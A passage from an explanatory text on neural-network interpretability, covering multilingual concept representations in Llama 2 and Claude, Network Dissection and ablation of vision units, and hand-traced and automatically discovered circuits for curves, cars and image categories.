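The prompts listed four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word to translate. In the version of Llama 2 with 80 layers, the activations went through three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens yields |
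| --- | --- |
| 1 to 40 | almost every word about equally likely |
| 41 to 70 | the correct word, but in English |
| 71 to 80 | the correct word in Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts rather than in English, and that English words lie closer to those concepts because so much of the training text was English. The logit lens always matches activations to the nearest word, even if they represent something more abstract. In the middle layers, most of the activation pattern pointed in directions that had little effect on the choice of the next word.

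An invented example with two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number represents the concept "flower" and the second represents the language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. Suppose the list for "flower" is (0.9, −0.4) and the list for "花" is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (5, 0) contain the concept but no language, and they give "flower" a score of 4.5 and "花" a score of 3.0. If a later layer changes the activations to (5, 5), the scores become 2.5 and 7.0. The logit lens would show the English word first and the Chinese word later, even though the model never translated anything into English.

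Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 2 translated the German and Russian words for "book" into Chinese. Between layers 16 and 26 of 32, the blocks of ordinary units made changes that were most similar to the English word. Zhang and colleagues call this a bridge through English. But their measure also compares activations with the lists for output words, so it has the same weakness as the logit lens.

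### Separating the concept from the language

Patching can test whether the model uses a concept and a language separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one to translate "book" from German into Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

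| Layers copied | Answer to the second prompt |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the answer is in a different language but expresses the same concept. At that position, the model has already selected Italian but has not yet received the word to translate. Copying activations at the word itself instead changed "lemon" to "book" and left the answer in Chinese.

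This could still mean that the model stores "book in German" as an indivisible unit and has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different source and target languages. If each activation pattern is the sum of a concept part z(C) and a language part z(ℓ), the average over k languages is

z(C) + (1/k) × Σᵢ z(ℓᵢ)

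so the concept remains intact while the language parts blur together. Indivisible units for different languages should interfere with one another instead. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than activations from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from mixing languages. Six other models, including the multilingual Aya 23, showed the same improvement or were consistent with it.

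This is good evidence for a shared concept, but that concept could be either language-neutral or English. If the model turned both the German and the Dutch word into something like "book in English", the average would preserve the concept just as well.

Circuit tracing gives similar results in a newer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's ordinary units with a larger set of sparse features and traced which features activated which others. In all three languages, shared features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in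 each language. However, the shared features acted more directly on English words than on words in other languages.

Together, these results suggest that the models share concepts between languages and that the shared concepts lie closer to English. It is less certain whether the language or the concept is determined first. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recalled facts, with the concept determined before the language. The language-first order may therefore apply to this type of translation prompt and not to multilingual models in general.

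All of this evidence comes from short prompts with one-word answers, often nouns for things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A translated sentence also has to preserve who did what to whom, and none of these experiments tested whether the shared representation includes this information.

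## Vision units that respond to nameable objects

A unit's activations in an image classifier form a map of the photograph, so a researcher can see where the unit is active. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used such maps to study a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each with one scene label and no object labels. Even so, many of its units responded to particular objects.

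The researchers first took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed objects one at a time, always choosing the one that contributed least to the correct scene's score, until the network gave a wrong answer. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, but a window remained in only 21 per cent. A bookcase remained in 96 per cent of bookstores. So the network's answers depend on objects, though the network wouldn't need a separate unit for each object for this to be true.

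To identify what each unit responded to, crowd workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the active region. They described what the regions had in common and marked the exceptions. A label counted if it fitted more than three quarters of the regions, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer had such a label. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of a different type.

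The number of units per object correlated with how common the object was in photographs of scenes (0.54), and more strongly with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative (0.84). That makes sense if training produces object units because they help tell scenes apart.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Asking people to describe every unit is slow, and newer networks have many thousands. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. (David Bau is not the Bau who led the study of tense units in translators.) They compiled Broden, a dataset of about 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, which range from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The procedure for one unit has four steps:

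1. Run every image through the network and find the value that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and keep the area above that value.
3. Compare this area with the area of each concept, over all images together, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index applied to pixels (those in both areas divided by those in at least one).
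4. Give the unit the name of the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

In this invented picture of 36 squares, C marks a car, U marks the squares where a unit is active, and B marks both.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | | | | U | U |
| 2 | | | | | U | U |
| 3 | C | C | C | C | B | U |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C | |
| 5 | C | C | C | C | C | |
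| 6 | C | C | C | C | C | |

The car covers 20 squares and the unit is active on 6, one of which is on the car. The union therefore has 20 + 6 − 1 = 25 squares, and the IoU is 1/25, or 0.04. The unit only just misses the cut-off, even though five of its six active squares lie outside the car. If the active area were one row lower, two squares would overlap, the IoU would be 2/24, or 0.083, and the unit would count as a car detector.

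But a unit can match a concept well and still score low. Since every unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, a unit that responded only to cars could score at most 0.1 if cars covered 5 per cent of the pixels. The cut-off is also well above chance. For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a random area of the same size would score about 0.0025. But each unit keeps its highest score across 1,197 concepts, so some matches could still be accidental. The 30 example units on the *Network Dissection* project page score between 0.058 and 0.293.

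### Which units earn labels

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, on scenes and compared the automatic labels for its units with human ones. The table shows how many units had a description that human raters confirmed, some of the types of concept, and how often raters accepted each kind of label for these units.

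| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Object parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human labels accepted (%) | 82 | 76 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| Automatic labels accepted (%) | 37 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 71 |

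Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The automatic labels are worst in the first layer, because Broden has no labels for many of the simple patterns that units respond to there. Even in the last layer, raters rejected more than a quarter of the labels.

Many units share a label, so there are fewer distinct concepts than labelled units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that was also trained on scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The researchers used a slightly different procedure, with a threshold of 1 per cent and a program that marked 1,825 concepts automatically. The program's average IoU with human markings of objects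 was only 0.234, so some errors in the labels may come from the program rather than the units.

Deeper networks generally cover more concepts. ResNet, the deepest in the original comparison, covered the most and AlexNet the fewest. Networks trained on scenes covered more than those trained on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units that responded to colour, since its input had none.

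A single label can miss part of what a unit responds to. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. Other researchers have fitted such units with logical formulas that can join several concepts with words like "or". When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 117 changed their concept, and for 96 of those the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. So the unit for white dogs may have been responding to something closer to "white and shaggy" than to "dog".

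### Units or arbitrary directions

Labels for single units would mean little if almost any combination of units matched one of the 1,197 concepts. To test whether this was the case, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each of the 256 new values was a weighted sum of the 256 original ones. This rotation loses no information, as with the rotated units for "wheel" and "fur".

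After a random rotation, the new directions matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units had. Partial rotations reduced the number more gradually. Broden is therefore not so large that every direction matches some concept, and single units are better places to look for concepts than random directions. A likely reason is that the network replaces negative values with zero separately for each unit, so it treats units differently from other directions.

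The comparison involves only random directions, so carefully chosen ones could match concepts even better than units do. A network can also classify about as well without units that a person can name. In a second test, the researchers kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original units and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

### Hits and false alarms

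Bau and colleagues tested how reliably the airplane unit in VGG-16 detects airplanes. The unit's IoU is 0.09, more than twice the cut-off. They used photographs from ImageNet, which the network had not trained on and which covers 1,000 kinds of object, two of them airplanes. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of airplanes above that value and the share of other images below it, was 85.6 per cent.

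That is a good result for one unit on a task it never trained on. But suppose both shares were 85.6 per cent and we took 1,000 images, one of each kind. About 1.7 of the 2 airplanes would exceed the value, but so would about 144 of the 998 other images, so an image that activated the unit would probably not be an airplane.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) make this objection in general in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They found that the most selective units in AlexNet missed many pictures of their object, responded to many pictures without it, or both. Units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had the same problem. Looking only at the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly hides this problem. If 50 of those images show lamps, the unit seems to detect lamps, but it might be inactive for a thousand other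 lamps.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This is right if a detector has to be reliable by itself. But they scored AlexNet's units against ImageNet's categories, which include many separate breeds of dog, so a unit that responds to dogs in general would score badly. A rule can also combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer, and for such a rule, whether the network uses the signs matters more than whether each one is reliable by itself.

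### Removing units one class at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found little sign that networks depend on their most selective units. They measured a unit's selectivity for a class as

S = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

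Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much worse the whole network performed. In a network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for one class had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from switching it off. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although early layers accounted for most of this. In an ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. They warned that studying selective units might be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

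Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One unit in their AlexNet scene classifier responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 kinds, those two losses amount to only 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

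For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss among 365 classes will always look large, so the researchers also removed random directions for comparison. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. A unit's selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but predicted the largest loss in any one class fairly well. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

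Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG-16 in 2020. They ranked the units by their importance on training images and measured the damage on different images, so a unit couldn't seem important through luck alone. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The first column of results shows the balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where random guessing would give 50. The second shows the accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes.

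| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (%) | All scenes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The pattern was similar for other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy in recognizing it to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

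This is much better evidence for a rule than the labels alone, because the network uses these units and the ones that matter for ski resorts are those a person would name. The rule is still incomplete, since the four units account for just over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Units that matter to only one class also tend to match concepts less well than units that matter to many. The experiment doesn't trace the connections that make a unit respond to snow, for example.

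The units also help explain some mistakes. Bau and colleagues made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class and to the false one. The network therefore still links objects to scenes by the same rule, but the units' labels are no longer accurate, because the bed unit is active where there is no bed.

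### Networks without selective units

Removing a unit shows whether a finished network relies on it, but not whether the network needed such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They minimised

L = L(classification) − α × (average selectivity of the units)

so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them.

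Reducing selectivity made a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet over 2 per cent more accurate. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. The researchers also checked whether selectivity had just moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that most of it had disappeared.

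An image classifier can evidently work without class-selective units. That doesn't contradict the ablations, because a network can use units it doesn't need, as with the syntactic heads in translators. A network could also have low selectivity for classes and still have units for parts that many classes share. With only ten classes, a unit for wheels might help identify both cars and trucks, which would lower its score on the selectivity index. The experiment therefore counts more against units that stand for a whole class than against units for parts or objects within a scene.

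### Features in vision Transformers

Recent work on vision Transformers often labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. For the activations h at one image patch, the autoencoder computes feature activations z and then a reconstruction ĥ,

z = ReLU(W(h − b)), ĥ = Vz + c

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrices W and V and the lists b and c are learned, and z is much longer than h. As *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus λ times the sum of the values in z. The second term makes each active feature costly, so only a few are active for any patch.

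Such features capture textures and parts of objects, much as the units of convolutional networks do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies that found nameable directions in the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses features from a middle layer of a vision Transformer to label organisms' physical traits in photographs.

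Most labelling methods still start from the images or patches that activate a feature most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that this works only when a feature responds to something in one place. In a Transformer, attention moves information between patches, so a feature may be active on a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the image. Someone who looked only at the active patches would call it a sky feature. To avoid this mistake, one has to change parts of the image and see which changes alter the feature's activation.

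Labels also need checking against images whose contents are known. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a common framework for this. It defines a unit as anything that turns an input into one number, so the same tests apply to single units, combinations of units and autoencoder features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses photographs of birds with annotated attributes and looks for features whose most strongly activating images share an attribute. This avoids relying on a person's impression, but it has the weakness that Gale and colleagues identified: it ignores birds that have the attribute but don't activate the feature.

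Better tests for vision are hard to build. Computer-generated scenes have known contents, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes them as too simple for large autoencoders. Researchers made a more realistic set of bird pictures by replacing one attribute at a time, but they designed it for a different type of model. The most direct check is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected from the feature's label.

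## Circuits for curves and cars in an image classifier

Removing the snow and mountain units from a scene classifier shows that the network uses them to recognise ski resorts, but not how it gets from pixels to "snow". Finding that out requires following the connections into a unit and working out what their weights do. A group at OpenAI did this by hand for parts of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

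In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claim that the typical unit in an image classifier responds to something a person can understand, and that the weights between two units also make sense once you know what each unit responds to. They call these claims speculative. Other researchers doubted that meaningful units exist at all, and some held that image classifiers respond to little more than texture. The group therefore picked a few units and collected as many kinds of evidence about each as they could.

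### Feature visualisation

The weight between two units is just a number until somebody knows what the units respond to. One way to find out is feature visualisation with an artificial image. The procedure starts from random noise x, computes how the unit's activation a would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shifts all the pixels accordingly:

x(new) = x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size, and the procedure repeats the step many times. If a unit has negative weights on the left of its grid and positive ones on the right, brightening a pixel on the right raises the activation and brightening one on the left lowers it. The procedure therefore darkens the left of the image and lightens the right, which makes an edge. For a unit in a later layer, the procedure computes the derivative through all the layers between the unit and the image, and the result can be an impossible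 dog's head, seen from several sides at once.

An artificial image generated to activate a unit is causal evidence of what activates it, because the procedure added everything in the image to raise the activation. Photographs can't provide this evidence. For example, the artificial image for one of InceptionV1's curve units shows a curve and no clock, but many of the photographs that most strongly activate the unit show clocks, so somebody who looked only at photographs might call it a clock unit.

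But an artificial image built to maximise a unit's activation shows only what the unit responds to most strongly. A unit that responds most strongly to curves might also respond weakly to something unrelated, and the image would not reveal that. Olah and colleagues therefore also looked at photographs that activate a unit to different degrees.

### Windows above wheels

One unit in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues traced it to units in the previous layer that respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. Each of these units connects to the car unit through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The window unit's weights are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, while the wheel unit's are negative at the top and positive at the bottom. The body unit's weights are positive, especially towards the bottom.

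A simplified version with invented numbers has only two positions, top and bottom:

| | Windows | Body | Wheels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The car unit adds up the weights for whatever is present, subtracts 2, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Picture | Sum | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car from the side | 2 + 1 + 2 − 2 | 3 |
| Car in long grass, wheels hidden | 2 + 1 − 2 | 1 |
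| Car upside down | −1 + 0 − 1 − 2 | 0 |
| House with windows on two floors | 2 − 1 − 2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Shop window above parked bicycles | 2 + 2 − 2 | 2 |

A person could state this rule as "windows above, wheels and bodywork below". Unlike the label "car detector", the rule predicts how the unit will respond to upside-down cars and shop windows. A researcher could test it by showing the network a row of bicycles under a shop window and checking whether the car unit wrongly activates, as the rule predicts.

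For the real car unit, the essay shows the weights and pictures of what the units respond to. It doesn't report how much of the unit's activation comes from these three inputs, or how often the rule predicts the activation correctly. There is therefore good evidence that this arrangement exists in the weights, but it is still unclear whether it is enough to explain the unit's activation.

The next layer makes the rule harder to follow. It spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs, instead of concentrating it in a better car unit. This is superposition of two things that seldom appear together. The network had already separated cars from other things before it mixed them together again, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing.

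Weights are also harder to interpret when units have several meanings. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

Olah and colleagues describe a longer, four-layer circuit for dogs' heads. One chain of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored chain to heads facing right. Each chain inhibits the other, and a later unit takes input from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way. The network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some connections bypass the two chains, so "left-facing head or right-facing head" describes only part of the computation.

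### Ten units for curves

The group studied curves in most detail, because curves are easy to draw and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten units in layer 3b. They all respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

To test one of these units on photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. His categories were curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves turned by more than 45 degrees, and images without a curve. The patches that activated the unit strongly reliably showed curves. Those that activated it weakly tended to show curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation.

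The results were less clear for ordinary inputs. The unit is active on 11 per cent of them, usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that most patches labelled as curves must have activated the unit weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors, so it gives no figures for how many curves the unit misses.

The paper instead weights each case by how strongly the unit was active. If a unit has an activation of 10 on each of 90 patches and 500 on each of two others, the 90 weak cases contribute 900 to its total output and the two strong ones contribute 1,000. By this measure, perfect and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output, a modest share for a curve detector. The other 45 per cent came from patches in which Cammarata had seen no such curve.

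Some of those patches may contain curves that he overlooked. Before the last step that removes negative values, the unit's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer,

a = b + Σⱼ w(j) × h(j)

so the contribution of each earlier unit j is exactly w(j) × h(j). The researchers constructed an image that showed the largest contributions for each patch, and faint curves appeared in many patches that had seemed to have none. They suggest that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. That may be right, but many of the earlier units also respond to curves, so an image made from their contributions will tend to contain curves in any case.

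Drawings offer a cleaner test because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised a curve unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines had a weak effect, and activation rose as the researchers gradually rounded a sharp angle into an arc. When they rotated photographs that strongly activated one unit, its activation fell and the unit for the next orientation became more active.

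In the drawings, changes in a curve that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. "Responds to curves in this orientation" is therefore a good description on average, but it doesn't predict the exact activation for a given curve.

The ten units also leave gaps, since none of them covers certain ranges of orientation well. Units that respond to two curves at once account for part of this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found further curve features that filled gaps between the known ones. These features were not apparent in any single unit, so a person who studied only single units would have missed part of how the network detects curves.

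Similar curve units appear in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks also contain unexpected units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Such units probably help find the outline of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues describe the evidence for these similarities between networks as anecdotal because they hadn't compared the weights systematically.

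### How small curves make a larger one

InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers, of which 3b is the third. In the first, some units respond to several small nested curves, and others to a line with short lines sticking out of it like the teeth of a comb. The next layer, 3a, has simple curve units that also respond weakly to the same curve upside down. The curve units in 3b don't respond to the upside-down curve.

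The main inputs to the 3b units are lines and the simpler curves from 3a. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights. When a 3a unit and a 3b unit have the same orientation, the large positive weights between them lie along a curve. The 3b unit is therefore most active when each point along a long curve has a short piece of curve running in roughly the right direction. When the two units have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

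Suppose a unit for arches checks five points along the arch. At each point, it adds 1 for a piece of an arch and subtracts 1 for a piece of a bowl (an upside-down arch). It then subtracts 2 from the total. A complete arch gives 5 − 2 = 3, and an arch missing two of its five pieces gives 1. A straight line that passes for a piece of an arch at one point gives −1, and a bowl gives −7. Both negative totals become zero. These invented numbers have the same order as the values that Cammarata and colleagues measured on photographs, where clean curves scored highest, followed by flawed curves, straight lines, and curves in opposing orientations. The negative weights could also explain why 3a units respond to upside-down curves but 3b units don't.

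This account is simplified. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two steps, and the published grids show those steps multiplied together, which ignores one point where the network replaces negative values with zero. The account also leaves out many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't understand.

The curve units in turn feed units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with weights that make sense for those shapes. A unit that responded to curves only by coincidence would be unlikely to fit so well with the layers before and after it.

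### Hand-written curve units

If this description of the algorithm is right, a person who knows it should be able to set the network's weights by hand, without training it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, using the main ideas of the circuit to build a small network. Its curve units approximated the trained ones on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations.

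Rebuilding the detector by hand gives stronger evidence than labeling it. Somebody who labels a unit "curve detector" can dismiss a surprising activation as noise, and readers will fill in the details of the label differently. To set the weights by hand, a person has to turn every part of the description into numbers, and if the description omits something important, the copy will respond differently from the original. Training can't make up for the omission, because nobody trained the copy. A person could also predict the mistakes of the copier that Shi and colleagues studied in 2016, but nobody rebuilt it by hand.

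A different algorithm could produce the same responses, but the researchers took the design from the trained weights, which makes such a coincidence much less likely.

Agreement on synthetic curves is still only a limited success. Photographs contain shadows, textures and partly hidden outlines, and the smaller weights that the hand-written version omits may matter there. A stricter test is to put the replacements into InceptionV1 and measure classification accuracy, since a rough copy might produce curve signals that the later layers can't use. Even a perfect score would cover only one family of early units, and a person who can write a curve detector is still far from being able to write the rule for telling a car from a bus.

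### Images that mislead

Much of the work on InceptionV1 relies on artificial images to establish what a unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) showed that these images can be misleading. They built circuits into a network that respond one way to photographs and another way to the images that arise during feature visualisation. The network still classified photographs as before, but visualising a unit produced a picture the researchers had chosen, unrelated to the unit's normal role.

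Nothing in ordinary training favours such a trick, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmanipulated networks process artificial images very differently from photographs. An artificial image may therefore strongly activate a unit through a path that photographs hardly activate, which weakens the claim that feature visualisation reveals what normally activates the unit.

The evidence for the curve units holds up against this objection better than most, because it also includes photographs, drawings, the weights into and out of them, and the hand-written copy, none of which depends entirely on artificial images. The car unit and the dog-head units have less independent support. Olah and colleagues point out that drawings and similar tests become laborious for complex features, and they rely more on the weights. But reading the weights requires knowing what the connected units respond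 to, and the main evidence for that is again artificial images and photographs.

Researchers can also measure whether people understand a unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Anyone who has worked out what the unit responds to should choose correctly, while guessing gives the right answer half the time.

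The study covered nine networks of very different sizes and ages. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the modern networks did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old, and some did worse. InceptionV1 may therefore have been a lucky choice, and its proportion of understandable units is a poor guide to newer classifiers. The test is lenient, because participants can choose correctly from a vague impression such as "something round". It also covers only single units, so it misses features that lie along other directions, such as Gorton's extra curve detectors.

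### Searching for circuits automatically

Olah and colleagues wrote of thousands of hours spent studying individual units. Automatic searches are much faster. They usually start from a whole category, such as "zebra", and identify the parts of the network that suffice to recognise it. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram and colleagues, 2024) found such parts from how activations in different layers depend on each other. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) reported in *EXP-CAM* that editing the circuits changed the network's predictions and could make it more robust.

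Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied this kind of search to vision Transformers with a method called Vi-CD. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and blocks of ordinary units. For each photograph of a zebra, they used a second version in which an image generator had replaced the zebra with plausible background. They then mixed the two runs. The input to component v is

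in(v) = Σᵤ [ i(u,v) × r(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) × r′(u) ]

where r(u) is the output of an earlier component u for the original photograph and r′(u) its output for the version without the zebra. The number i(u,v) is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. If the network still answers "zebra", the information about the zebra must have travelled through the circuit. The search tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference to the score for "zebra".

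In ViT-B, a standard vision Transformer, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the chosen category. The best competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and random selections did far worse. Circuits for similar categories overlapped more. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared many connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit and few with the revolver circuit.

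Repeating the search with different photographs of the same category gave a somewhat different circuit, with a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8, meaning that two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. The search may also be unstable, since small early differences can compound, and the overlap increased when they used more photographs. In either case, researchers cannot identify one set of connections as the network's procedure for recognising a zebra.

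The researchers also tested whether they could use the circuits to change the network's behaviour. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, tends to misclassify a picture if somebody writes the name of another object on it. They found the circuits through which the writing acts and subtracted the activation pattern that it adds there. This cut the success rate of such attacks from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent when the text was large, while accuracy on untouched pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Text around the border was harder to counter, and suppressing it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

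Another test used image captions with words for weapons inserted. Steering through the circuit for assault rifles reduced the rate at which the model chose these captions from 11.7 to 5.2 per cent. Steering through random connections reduced it to 9.1 per cent, so about 40 per cent of the effect didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

### Circuits with a guarantee

To deal with the instability, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ran a search 1,000 times for each category, each time deleting every example photograph with a probability of 0.6. They kept only the units that the search selected almost every time. If τ is the required share of runs and p the deletion probability, the result provably stays the same for up to

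r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the set of photographs, where the brackets mean rounding down. A change is an added, removed or replaced photograph, and the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. With their usual settings for vision, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes at the same τ, each run would have to delete almost nine photographs in ten. That is feasible with larger sets of examples, and the paper reports guarantees for up to 59 changes.

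The table shows the accuracy of circuits in ResNet-101, a deep convolutional classifier, with the share of units they use in brackets. The researchers found all the circuits using ImageNet. The other two datasets contain photographs that differ from ImageNet's in ways that make them hard to classify.

| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
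| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

A third of the network does so much better than the whole largely because of how the circuit was scored. Anani and colleagues tested the crocodile circuit only on photographs of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. Removing units that support other answers raises the score on this test even if it makes the network worse at telling crocodiles from logs.

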